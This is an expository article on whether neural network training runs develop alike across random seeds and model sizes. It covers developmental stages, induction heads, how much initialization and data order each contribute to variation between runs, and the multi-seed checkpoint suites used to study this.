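# Consistency of neural network development across random seeds and model sizes

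## Training runs, random seeds and developmental stages

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The weights start at random values. The network makes predictions on a batch of examples, an optimizer (the rule for changing weights) shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have improved those predictions, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of thousands of times. A run is one complete training, from the starting weights to the last step. Two runs on the same data end with different weights if their random choices differ, but they may still acquire the same abilities in the same order and form similar internal parts. Researchers have looked for such regularities in tiny networks that do modular arithmetic and in language models with billions of weights.

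### Loss, steps and checkpoints

A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss measures how badly it does this. For each position in a text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next, and compute the negative logarithm. The loss is the average over many positions and many texts:

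loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(next token | preceding tokens)

A token that the model gave probability 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave probability 1/100 adds 4.6. An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over its vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its loss starts near log 50,257, or 10.8. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss and carries the same information.

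Researchers usually look first at a run's loss curve, but it gives only a coarse picture. Trott points out in *How a model got its weights* that each point on the curve averages over many different things, so the curve may not show whether a model learned grammar and word meaning together or thousands of steps apart. Researchers therefore also track narrower quantities, such as accuracy on a grammar test or the behaviour of a single component. A quantity's trajectory is the series of values it takes over a run, and the onset of a behaviour is the point where its trajectory first rises clearly above the starting level.

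Each training step, or update, changes the weights once, using one batch of text. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) describe a typical setup in *PolyPythias*. They took five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, and trained each size nine more times, for a total of ten runs per size. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and each run lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. Each run has 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step.

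If a behaviour appears between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a Pythia run, the checkpoints can only place it within a span of two billion tokens, which is too wide for studying some events. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, could not use OLMo, another open model family, because its first checkpoint after the start comes at 4 billion tokens, when the change they wanted to observe was probably over.

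A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator and so determines its random choices. In the PolyPythias runs, the seed determines the model's initial weights (its initialization) and the order of the training data. The training software shuffles whole documents and then packs them end to end into sequences, so a new seed produces sequences that no other run contains. Trott's essay describes these runs as sharing one data order, but the PolyPythias paper, which is the better authority, reports that both the initialization and the data order vary. Runs with the same seed can still differ, because processors may add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently, an effect known as hardware nondeterminism.

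### What forms during training

We can describe a half-trained language model's behavior by comparing it with simpler predictors. A unigram predictor ignores context and gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency, so "the" always scores high and "zoologist" always low. An n-gram predictor uses the preceding n − 1 words. If "salt" occurs 1,000 times in a text collection and "and" follows it 300 times, the bigram (n = 2) probability of "and" after "salt" is 0.3. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared more than 1,400 checkpoints with such predictors and found that, as training went on, the models most closely resembled predictors with increasingly large n.

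Most current language models are transformers, in which attention heads move information between positions in the text. Each layer has several heads. At each position, a head divides a fixed amount of attention over that position and the earlier ones, and copies in a mixture of the information at those positions. A previous-token head spends most of its attention on the token immediately before. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

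Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how previous-token heads and induction heads work together. Suppose a text contains "red kite" and later "red" again. A previous-token head in one layer records at the position of "kite" that "red" came before it. At the second "red", an induction head in a later layer uses this information to attend to "kite" and raises the probability that "kite" comes next. The usual test for induction heads is a sequence of random tokens repeated once. Stored word statistics don't help predict random tokens, so a head that attends to the right place in the second half must be using the context.

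A developmental stage is a stretch of training in which a characteristic behaviour or internal structure takes shape. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights. Up to step 900, its predictions approached those of a bigram predictor. Between steps 900 and 6,500, it began to use word position and to predict common three- and four-token sequences. Previous-token heads formed between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and induction heads between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The stage boundaries depend somewhat on the method used to find them. Hoogland and colleagues placed them at plateaus in an estimate of how freely the weights can move without raising the loss, and they acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance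 for calling something a plateau.

Some changes come late in training. In grokking, a network succeeds on unseen examples long after it has fit the training examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described this in small transformers. In its best-known example, division modulo 97, a network reached nearly perfect accuracy on its training equations before step 1,000, but on the remaining equations only near step 1,000,000.

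### Three things "alike" can mean

Two training runs can develop alike in order, timing or structure. They can go through the same stages in the same sequence, begin those stages at the same points on a stated measure of training progress, or form the same internal parts with the same functions. Evidence for one of these similarities is often wrongly taken as evidence for the others.

An invented pair of runs shows why. Runs A and B are two-layer transformers with the same batch size and different seeds. Both match word frequencies by step 100 and bigrams by step 500. At step 1,000 both begin to complete repeated phrases, so that after one "red kite" they predict "kite" at the next "red". Run A uses the pair of heads described above. In run B, a first-layer head attends from the new "red" to the old one and retrieves its position, say 12. A second-layer head then attends to position 13, which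 holds "kite". The two networks make the same predictions on ordinary repeated phrases, and their trajectories coincide at every checkpoint, but switching off the previous-token heads stops the copying only in A.

The claim about timing is meaningful only if it specifies whether training time is measured in steps, tokens or computation. The choice hardly matters for repeated runs of one configuration, because every step uses the same number of tokens and the same amount of computation. When batch size or model size differs between runs, they can be at the same point by one measure and at different points by another.

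Aoyama and colleagues supply a clean case. They trained GPT-2-style models with batches of 4 to 512 sequences and contexts (the length of one sequence) of 4 to 2,048 tokens, and recorded when induction heads appeared. With B for batch size and C for context length, their fitted rule is

steps to onset ≈ T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62), where T = e^13.26

Each step consumes B · C tokens, so multiplying through gives

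tokens to onset ≈ T · B^0.63 · C^0.38

The exponent on batch size B is negative in the first rule, which predicts onset in steps, and positive in the second, which predicts it in tokens. At a context of 1,024 tokens, raising the batch from 16 sequences to 512 lowers the predicted onset from about 2,800 steps to about 780, but raises it from about 46 million tokens to about 410 million, roughly a ninefold increase. Which run reaches onset earlier therefore depends on the unit. Most of the points used in the fit came from a single seed, though Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the configurations with two more seeds and found little spread.

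Compute, the total amount of arithmetic, is a third possible measure of training progress. A network with ten times as many weights does roughly ten times as much arithmetic per token, so if a small and a large model both acquire a behaviour after two billion tokens, the large one has used about ten times as much compute.

Models can also be compared when they reach the same loss, rather than at the same training step. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed models with up to 175 billion weights and reports that models at comparable perplexity make similar predictions regardless of size. Matching models by loss guarantees that they perform equally well on average, but not that the same tokens are easy or hard for each of them, so the finding is informative about the second point.

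### Five ways for a mechanism to correspond

The claim about structure is also ambiguous, because two networks can have the "same" component in more than one sense. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five axes along which a mechanism in one model may correspond to a mechanism in another.

Functional correspondence requires only that some part of each model does the same job, wherever that part is. For example, all ten runs of a given size might contain a head that attends to the previous token. Developmental correspondence also requires the part to appear at a similar point in training, such as after about two billion tokens. Positional correspondence means that the part has the same location, either absolute (always layer 3) or relative (always about halfway up the stack of layers). Relational correspondence means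 that the part is connected to other parts in the same way. For example, induction heads might always sit in the layer directly after the previous-token heads that feed them. Configurational correspondence is geometrical, and would hold if heads with a certain function always occupied the same region in the space of possible weights.

Claims about a head's position across training runs can specify its layer but not its index within that layer. The heads in a layer all receive the same input, and the layer adds up their outputs, so swapping all the weights of head 1 and head 3 does not change what the network computes. Which head becomes the previous-token head is therefore arbitrary, as Trott puts it, and a finding about "head 3 of layer 2" applies only to one run. When he measured previous-token heads in repeated Pythia runs, their timing agreed closely across runs and their position much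 less.

Trott thinks two circuits probably need to match only on the functional axis to count as implementing the same function. The other four axes describe how similar the circuits are in other respects. Runs A and B above match functionally, developmentally and by layer, but not relationally.

The literature also disagrees about what an induction head is. Trott defines induction heads as part of a circuit with a previous-token head, so run B has none. Olsson and colleagues deliberately define them by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, so the second-layer head in run B qualifies. A claim that induction heads appear in every run can therefore be about behaviour alone or also about wiring, depending on the definition.

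### Claims that rest on one run

This matters more because studies of development do not routinely use many runs. In *Position*, which urges the field to study training dynamics, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain that most circuit analysis examines a single model, often at a single checkpoint. When researchers find a circuit in the smallest GPT-2, they usually cannot say whether it also exists in the next size up, in another seed, or halfway through training. Biderman and colleagues do not consider averaging over seeds a neutral remedy, because it treats seed-specific details as noise from the start, when sometimes those details are what needs explaining.

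Some groups check whether their findings hold across seeds. Hoogland and colleagues based their detailed account on one run and present it as a case study, but they also repeated the stage analysis on five seeds. The first four stages appeared in all five, though in three of them the procedure split the last part of training into more pieces. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of attention heads that help to separate the senses of ambiguous words, focuses mostly on two models, Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. Its appendix examines nine seeds of the smaller model at all 154 checkpoints to check whether the candidate heads arise at similar times and in similar places.

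Trott considers a reasonable reply to this complaint, which is that interpretability could aim to describe individual models without generalizing to others. That aim is sensible for someone who has to explain a fault in one deployed network, because other seeds are irrelevant to that task. But it does not match how papers usually present their results, as claims about what language models in general learn and when.

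Because their compute was limited, van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters, choosing more seeds and closely spaced checkpoints over larger models. They mention one larger set of repeated runs, in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was trained ten times on 210 billion tokens each, but the intermediate checkpoints were not publicly available.

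## Where differences between runs come from

Two PolyPythias runs with different seeds differ in both initialization and data order. To learn which matters more, several groups have varied one while holding the other fixed, and most found about the same spread of results either way. This is probably because training amplifies small differences so strongly that the size and origin of the first difference soon stop mattering.

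### How randomness enters a run

To initialize the network, the program usually draws each weight from a normal distribution centred on zero, whose width depends on the number of inputs to the layer. It then shuffles the training data, which determines the examples in each batch and so the direction of each update. Some training recipes also add randomness inside the network. Dropout, for example, switches off random units at every step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Image classifiers often also train on randomly flipped or cropped copies of images, a practice called data augmentation.

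A seed can fix all of these choices, but not hardware nondeterminism. Because computers round after each addition, a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

Ordinary 32-bit numbers carry about seven significant digits, so each rounding error is small, but a training step contains a great many sums, some of them very long. A graphics processor splits a long sum among units that work in parallel, and the fastest routines add the partial results in whatever order they arrive. That order can vary between runs, which changes the rounding and therefore the total. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested one such operation in cuDNN, a widely used library of neural-network routines,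 and saw its output change by 0.003% between repetitions. Switching the nondeterminism off made training about 15% slower.

### How a tiny difference grows

Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with every source of randomness fixed. They then trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, about 5 · 10⁻¹⁰. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 after three, when one network was at 41.27% and the other at 30.85%. Both networks finished training with accuracies near 90%.

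They also trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, varying only that source. For the last row of the table, they changed one randomly chosen weight by one bit in each run.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test pictures on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
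| cuDNN nondeterminism | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Redrawing every starting weight had almost the same effect as slightly changing one. The effects were also similar in a small recurrent language model. Its perplexity was about 75, with a standard deviation of 0.20 when only the initialization varied, 0.19 when only dropout and a related random operation varied, and 0.19 after one-bit changes. The effects differed more on MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, where pairs of networks that differed by one bit disagreed on 0.30% of pictures, compared with 0.56% when all the sources of randomness varied.

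A small difference between two runs can grow because each update depends on the current weights. As a simple model, suppose the loss along one direction is a valley, ½cw², where w is the weight and c the curvature. With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by (1 − ηc), so two runs move closer together if the learning rate is small enough. On a ridge, where the loss is −½cw², each step multiplies w by (1 + ηc), and the runs move apart. If ηc is 0.01, a gap of 5 · 10⁻¹⁰ between their weights grows to 1 in about 2,150 steps.

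The loss of a linear model has no ridges, and Summers and Dinneen found that one-bit changes to such a model changed none of its test predictions. Runs diverged again when they added one hidden layer. But the ridge model is too simple for real networks. It predicts that the gap between runs grows exponentially, whereas Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, followed pairs of slightly different runs and found no exponential growth in either the distance between their weights or a second measure of separation. They do not settle what determines how fast the runs separate.

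### Copying a network partway through training

The second measure comes from a test by Frankle and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, which can show when later randomness stops affecting where a run ends up. It has four steps:

1. Train a network to step k.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own data order and augmentation.
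4. Measure performance along the straight line between the two final sets of weights.

A point on this line is a network whose every weight is a blend of the two corresponding weights, W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1. The barrier is the largest excess of the blended network's loss L over the matching blend of the two final losses:

barrier = max over α of [ L(W(α)) − αL(W₁) − (1 − α)L(W₂) ]

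If both copies finish with a loss of 0.1 and the half-and-half network has a loss of 2.0, the barrier is at least 1.9. A barrier near zero suggests that both copies lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. In that case, the data order after step k did not decide which basin the run reached. Repeating the test for different values of k shows when in training the basin was determined. Kwok and colleagues put this point within the first few epochs for the image classifiers in this early work.

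The basin a network settles into also affects its structure. A "winning ticket" is a small subset of a network's connections that matches the full network's accuracy when trained alone from its original starting weights. *Model Merging* (2026) recounts the finding that copies with no barrier between them share the same winning ticket.

Kwok and colleagues made the test more sensitive. They trained both copies on identical data in identical order and slightly changed the weights of one copy at the moment of copying, so any later difference had to come from that change. In an image classifier at the start of training, changing a single weight produced a large barrier. The same changes mattered far less when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes about a tenth the size of the initial weights produced a barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower initial rise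 in the learning rate both made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the sensitivity at the start.

Kwok and colleagues tested whether barriers arose only because the two copies ordered their neurons differently. Swapping two neurons or two attention heads in a layer changes a network's weights but not the function it computes, yet blending its weights with those of a shuffled copy would give a network that performs badly. The researchers reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as possible, and the barriers did not shrink. A better matching method might still reduce them, but this one does lower barriers between networks with different initializations, and the copies' internal activations also differed. The copies therefore probably computed somewhat different functions.

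Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then let one source of randomness vary. The final accuracies spread nearly as much as when it varied from the start, so they did not find the start of training especially sensitive. The two results are compatible because a network's basin can be determined early in training, before its final accuracy is determined to within a tenth of a point. Two networks in the same basin can still answer individual examples differently, and noise that continues for 450 epochs has much more opportunity to produce such differences than a single change does.

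Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, but language models show a similar contrast between separate and shared starts. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that averaging the weights of language models trained from separate initializations produced a model that scored close to chance on benchmarks. Averaging models that had continued training from one shared model worked well. But sharing a trained starting point does not guarantee stability. Kwok and colleagues took BERT, an older language model, at three points in its original training and trained copies of each checkpoint further on specific tasks. On two of the tasks, copies of the checkpoint with the most original training ended up with the largest barriers between them.

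### How long the starting weights matter

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) asked whether a trained network's accuracy still depends on how large its starting weights were. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the initial weights set to 25 different overall scales, using ten seeds for each. They measured memory of initialization as the gap between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across the scales.

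When networks were trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a low learning rate and batches of 128 pictures, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a gap of 26.5 points. SGD moves each weight against its gradient by an amount set by the learning rate. The gap appeared even though all the networks fitted more than 99.5% of their training pictures, and extending training from 300 epochs to 5,000 left it almost unchanged. Adam, AdamW and Muon, optimizers that adapt the size or direction of their updates, left gaps of only 4 to 5 points under the same conditions, and a standard, well-tuned SGD recipe left no gap.

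Das and colleagues explain this by measuring training time in units other than epochs. For plain SGD they propose

T = (1/b) · Σ η²

where b is the batch size, η is the learning rate at each step and the sum runs over all steps. Going from 300 to 5,000 epochs multiplies T by about 17, while a hundredfold higher learning rate multiplies it by 10,000. That change to the learning rate did cut the gap at batch size 128 to 8.1 points. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, erases the initial scale more directly. A learning rate ten times the original, combined with strong decay, left 0.3 points.

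Training can remove a network's dependence on the scale of its starting weights without removing its dependence on the particular random draw. Das and colleagues averaged over seeds before comparing scales, so their measure cannot detect dependence on the draw. Adam and weight decay both reduced dependence on the initial scale, but Kwok and colleagues found that both made runs more sensitive to small changes. An optimizer can bring all runs to a similar overall weight size and still send them to different basins.

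### Separating initialization from data order

In a crossed design, researchers train one network for every combination of several initialization seeds and several data-order seeds. The results form a grid with one row per initialization and one column per data order. Their variance has three parts: I, which comes from differences between row averages; D, which comes from differences between column averages; and P, the remainder, which arises when an initialization does well with one data order and badly with another.

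Varying both the initialization and the data order gives a variance of I + D + P, where I and D are the separate contributions of initialization and data order, and P is the contribution of their interaction. On average, varying only the initialization gives I + P, and varying only the data order gives D + P. Adding these two variances counts P twice, so their sum equals the total only if P is zero.

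Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) used this design on BERT in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, crossing 25 initializations with 25 data orders on each of three language tasks and 15 with 15 on a fourth, for a total of 2,100 runs. Every run began from the same trained BERT, and the initialization seed affected only a new final layer with 0.0006% of the model's weights. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, the standard deviation of the 0-to-1 score was 0.061 across all runs. It averaged 0.058 among runs with the same initialization and 0.059 among runs with the same data order. Fixing the initialization therefore removed about 10% of the variance, and fixing the data order removed about 6%. The remaining variance, more than 80%, came from the particular combination of the two or from randomness that neither seed controlled.

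Some of the spread came from runs that failed, doing no better than always giving the most common answer. Dodge and colleagues also report that some seeds were reliably better than others, and that one initialization ranked in the top three on all four tasks. However, their significance tests compare the best and worst seeds, which were chosen from the results, so the p-values overstate the evidence for a difference.

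*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tested every combination of five initialization seeds and three data orders. Neither factor affected accuracy on test examples that resembled the training data. On examples unlike the training data, both factors changed accuracy by similar amounts, often by 10 points or more and in the most extreme case by over 90.

### Seeds in language-model pretraining

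Dodge and colleagues' runs all inherited the same trained weights, so they say little about models trained from scratch. Kim and colleagues provide a small test of that case. They trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of web text, repeated many times, using hardware that gave bit-for-bit identical results. Initialization and data order were the only sources of randomness. They trained five models for each of three conditions:

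| What varied | Standard deviation of final loss |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.0082 |
| Initialization only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

These are small numbers. By Kim and colleagues' own fitted formula, a model of this size has a loss of about 3.6, so the spread is roughly 0.2% of the loss. If the two factors contributed independently, varying both would give a standard deviation of

√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105

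The measured value is 0.0082. If the figures are taken at face value, about 63% of the variance comes from the pairing P, 23% from the initialization and 14% from the data order. This fits the idea that changing either the initialization or the data order is enough to make runs diverge, and that changing both adds little more.

Five runs are too few to establish those shares. For normally distributed results, a 95% confidence interval based on five runs extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimated standard deviation. The true value for initialization could therefore lie anywhere between 0.0046 and 0.022, and the interval for data order is almost the same, so it is unclear which factor has the larger effect. The results are also consistent with the factors simply adding, because 0.0105 lies well within the interval around 0.0082. In Kim and colleagues' other comparison, which averaged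 the predictions of several models, the order was reversed, and varying the data order helped slightly more than varying the initialization.

The stronger evidence that the effects of different sources of randomness don't simply add up comes from Summers and Dinneen, who used 100 runs per condition. If their four sources were independent, the combined standard deviation would be 0.47 points, but they measured 0.26 ± 0.02. They tested image classifiers, so the same conclusion is plausible but not established for language models.

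In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained a larger model, with 1.3 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens under eight seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They varied by up to 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, which test the retrieval of facts from documents. These figures, which are not standard deviations, may be gaps between the best and worst of the eight runs, in which case 4 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was relatively stable, consistent with the small spread of loss in Kim and colleagues' models.

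Allen-Zhu repeated the experiment with the data order fixed and only the initialization varying. Scores still varied substantially, and he reports similar overall results, so initialization alone is enough to change benchmark scores at this size. The experiment did not include runs with the initialization fixed and the data order varying, so it doesn't show which factor has the larger effect.

EleutherAI's Pythia models seem to offer the missing comparison. Besides runs that vary both factors, the PolyPythias suite includes "data-seed" and "weight-seed" runs of a model with 160 million weights, meant to vary only the data order or only the initialization. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used them to study how the contributions of different kinds of training text change during a run. The broad pattern was the same in both sets, with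 perhaps slightly more variation when the data order changed.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) later compared the released checkpoints with the original Pythia-160M and concluded that the weight-seed runs are not the independent initializations they were meant to be. It describes them as a "perturbed reproduction" of Pythia-160M, with the same initialization and data order, although some weights differ at step 0. If that is right, these runs cannot be used to measure the effect of a fully new initialization. They still suggest that changing only some of the initial weights can have large effects, because by step 143,000 their weights were about as far from the original model's as those of the data-seed runs.

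The same check showed that the data-seed runs do share Pythia-160M's initialization, so they can still be used to test the effect of data order alone. But their data orders differ from those in the documentation and from those of the runs that vary both initialization and data order. The check also confirmed that the first three of these latter runs have initializations that match their labels.

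## Stages shared by repeated language-model runs

To find out whether repeated runs pass through the same stages, researchers need several runs of one configuration with closely spaced checkpoints. Few such collections exist because each run takes a lot of computation. One BERT run of the kind described below took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised processors.

### The available suites

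In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained BERT-Base 25 times. BERT fills in masked words using the text on both sides, whereas GPT-style models predict the next token. They provided intermediate checkpoints for five of the runs, starting at step 20,000. In *Subspace Chronicles* (2023), Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues found that the models had almost finished improving on many language tasks by then, so they retrained the five models from their original starting weights, on similar text, and saved 29 extra checkpoints from the first 20,000 steps.

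Stanford's Mistral project, unrelated to the French company, trained GPT-2 models of two sizes with five seeds each. Michaelov and colleagues analysed four of the five runs at each size, leaving out one seed because its medium-sized run has a known fault. They also trained 18 small models, using six seeds each for the Pythia transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention heads.

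| Suite | Models | Runs | Training | Checkpoints per run | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base, 12 layers | 25 | 2,000,000 steps of 256 sequences | 28 for five runs, final only for the rest | Checkpoints, but not the training text |
| Mistral | GPT-2, about 120M and 350M parameters | 5 per size | 400,000 steps of 0.5M tokens | About 600 | Checkpoints |
| PolyPythias | Pythia, 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters | 10 per size | 143,000 steps of 2.1M tokens | 154 | Checkpoints and shuffled training text |
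| Michaelov and colleagues | Pythia 160M, RWKV 169M, Mamba 130M | 6 per architecture | 4,000 steps of 0.5M tokens | 73 | Checkpoints |

PolyPythias has the widest range of sizes and the most seeds per size with intermediate checkpoints. All fifty runs were trained on the Pile, a large collection of English documents. Runs of the same size differ only in the seed, which changes the initialization and the data order together.

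### Accuracy and gender agreement

van der Wal and colleagues tested the PolyPythias models on eight benchmarks. On four of them even the largest models did no better than guessing, so those four reveal nothing about stages. The other four were ARC-Easy and SciQ, which consist of science questions, PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and LAMBADA. On these, accuracy starts to rise near step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The ten curves for each size stay close together, apart from two abnormal runs at 410M. (Runs that leave chance level together may still choose different answers.)

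The timing is fairly coarse. To save computation, van der Wal and colleagues measured accuracy at steps 512, 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, and then every 10,000 steps. If one seed began to improve at step 1,200 and another at step 2,500, this would appear only as a difference in their scores at step 3,000.

Gender agreement appears earlier. The test uses pairs of sentences such as "Mary hurt herself" and "Mary hurt himself", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The models begin to improve between steps 100 and 1,000, though their scores are still low at step 1,000. Over the same period, they develop a strong preference for male words such as "man" over "woman" in simple templates. Scores on a broader test of gender stereotypes rise at about the same time but less sharply. The bias scores vary considerably between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues plausibly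 attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias, but they did not check this explanation.

The runs also share a decline in accuracy between steps 10,000 and 100,000, which occurs at every size except 410M and is largest in the smallest models. Following earlier work, van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to saturation. A small model has to score tens of thousands of possible next tokens from a short list of internal numbers, and late in training that list can no longer represent all the distinctions the output layer needs.

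### Probing for linguistic information

Benchmarks measure only a model's answers. To measure what its internal activations contain, researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the activations. The model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

A probe's accuracy can mislead. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probes on untrained BERT models already scored above 60% on parts of speech and on coreference (which words refer to the same thing). An untrained network still gives each word a consistent random vector, and a probe can memorise which vectors belong to nouns. They therefore also measured description length. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender must transmit all the correct labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can transmit a probe and then whatever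 extra information the receiver needs to correct its predictions:

description length = −E[ Σ log₂ p(label | activations) ] + KL(probe ‖ prior)

The first term is the code length of the labels, given the probabilities the probe assigns to them. It is an average (E) because the method gives the probe's weights a range of values rather than exact ones. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the code length of the probe, and it grows as the probe moves away from a prior that favours weights near zero.

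For example, suppose 1,000 words fall equally into two classes. Encoding their labels takes 1,000 bits without a probe, but only 152 bits with a probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9. If describing the probe takes another 100 bits, the total description length is 252 bits. A probe that had to memorise individual words might be equally accurate but take 600 bits to describe, for a total of 752. The published curves divide each description length by the length for the same network at step 0, so a falling ratio means that the information has become easier to read out.

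The third measure is the subspace angle. A linear probe picks out a few directions in the space of activations, and these directions span a subspace. To compare two probes A and B, take perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace, arrange them as the columns of matrices Q_A and Q_B, and compute

angles = arccos( singular values of Q_Aᵀ Q_B )

If each probe has a single direction, this is the ordinary angle between two lines, 0° if they coincide and 90° if they are perpendicular. The angle between probes from successive checkpoints shows how far the encoding of a property has moved, even when the probe's accuracy has not changed.

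van der Wal and colleagues applied all three measures to the PolyPythias models on seven tasks: parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, coreference, named entities, semantic tags, sentiment and topic. Probe scores start to improve around step 1,000, rise quickly until about step 10,000 and then stay level, except in the smaller models. Description lengths stop changing at about the same point. The angle between successive checkpoints grows until step 1,000, stays high until step 10,000 and then falls to about 20°. Part of the early growth may be an artefact, because the gaps between the released checkpoints double in length over the first 512 steps. The trajectories also correlate strongly between model sizes.

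The PolyPythias paper is inconsistent about when most learning happens. Its introduction calls steps 1,000 to 10,000 the "initial" phase and steps 10,000 to 100,000 the "critical" phase, and a heading in the discussion places most improvements in the critical phase. But directly under that heading, van der Wal and colleagues write that most learning, by all their metrics, occurs between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The probing results support the earlier range, and most of the models lose accuracy in the later one. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with PolyPythias, use "critical learning phase" for steps 1,000 to 10,000, so the heading is probably a slip. The PolyPythias analysis of weight statistics has a similar mismatch, with two transitions placed between steps 1,000 and 10,000 in the text but between steps 18,000 and 73,000 in the table.

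The five BERT runs show the order of learning in more detail. Probe scores for parts of speech and topic come within 10% of their final values by step 10,000. Word classes with few members, such as pronouns and determiners, settle early. Scores for dependencies and coreference take until about step 100,000 to come within 10% of their final values. Scores for named entities, including people and organisations, continue to improve after that, probably because new names keep appearing in the training data. Scores for sentiment and inference (whether one sentence follows from another) rise early and then slightly again after step 100,000. Scores differ little between seeds.

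In the same runs, networks with similar timing can still encode a task differently. Probes for the same task at the same step are more than 80° apart when they come from different seeds, and about 60° apart when they come from two runs with the same initialization and slightly different text. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the initialization affects the encoding more than small changes in the data do. But the large angle between seeds is weak evidence that the networks work differently, because two unrelated small subspaces of BERT's 768-dimensional activation space are almost always close to perpendicular. The probes draw most of their information from similar layers across seeds.

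### Learning curves for individual tokens

A benchmark score averages over many questions, so runs could have matching scores while learning different questions at different times. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tested this by following one million individual tokens through five training runs of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Each run had its own initialization and its own shuffle of 5.1 billion tokens of web text. Each lasted a million steps and produced 222 checkpoints, 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart at the end.

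The text the models generate roughly shows the stages. At step 100, 99.8% of the generated tokens are "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of completions contain the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, most completions are coherent sentences, though 10.8% still repeat some three-word phrase at least three times. That share falls to 4.7% by the end of training. The models' predictions are most similar to a unigram predictor's around step 1,000, and then to those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram predictors in turn. The runs are most similar to each other at the unigram stage, become slightly less similar as they approach the 5-gram stage, and then grow more similar again.

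Chang and colleagues recorded the surprisal of each token in its context at every checkpoint and fitted a smooth curve to the results. Surprisal is the loss on a single token, measured in bits. They define a token's age of acquisition as the point where its curve first falls halfway from chance to its lowest value. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, chance is 15.6 bits, so a token whose curve has a minimum of 3.6 bits counts as acquired when the curve first reaches 9.6 bits.

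These ages, on a logarithmic scale of steps, have a correlation of 0.84 between runs. The correlation is 0.98 for final surprisal and 0.79 for a measure of forgetting, the total amount by which a curve rises again after falling. The bumps in the curves also recur, and a typical token's curve in one run is closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

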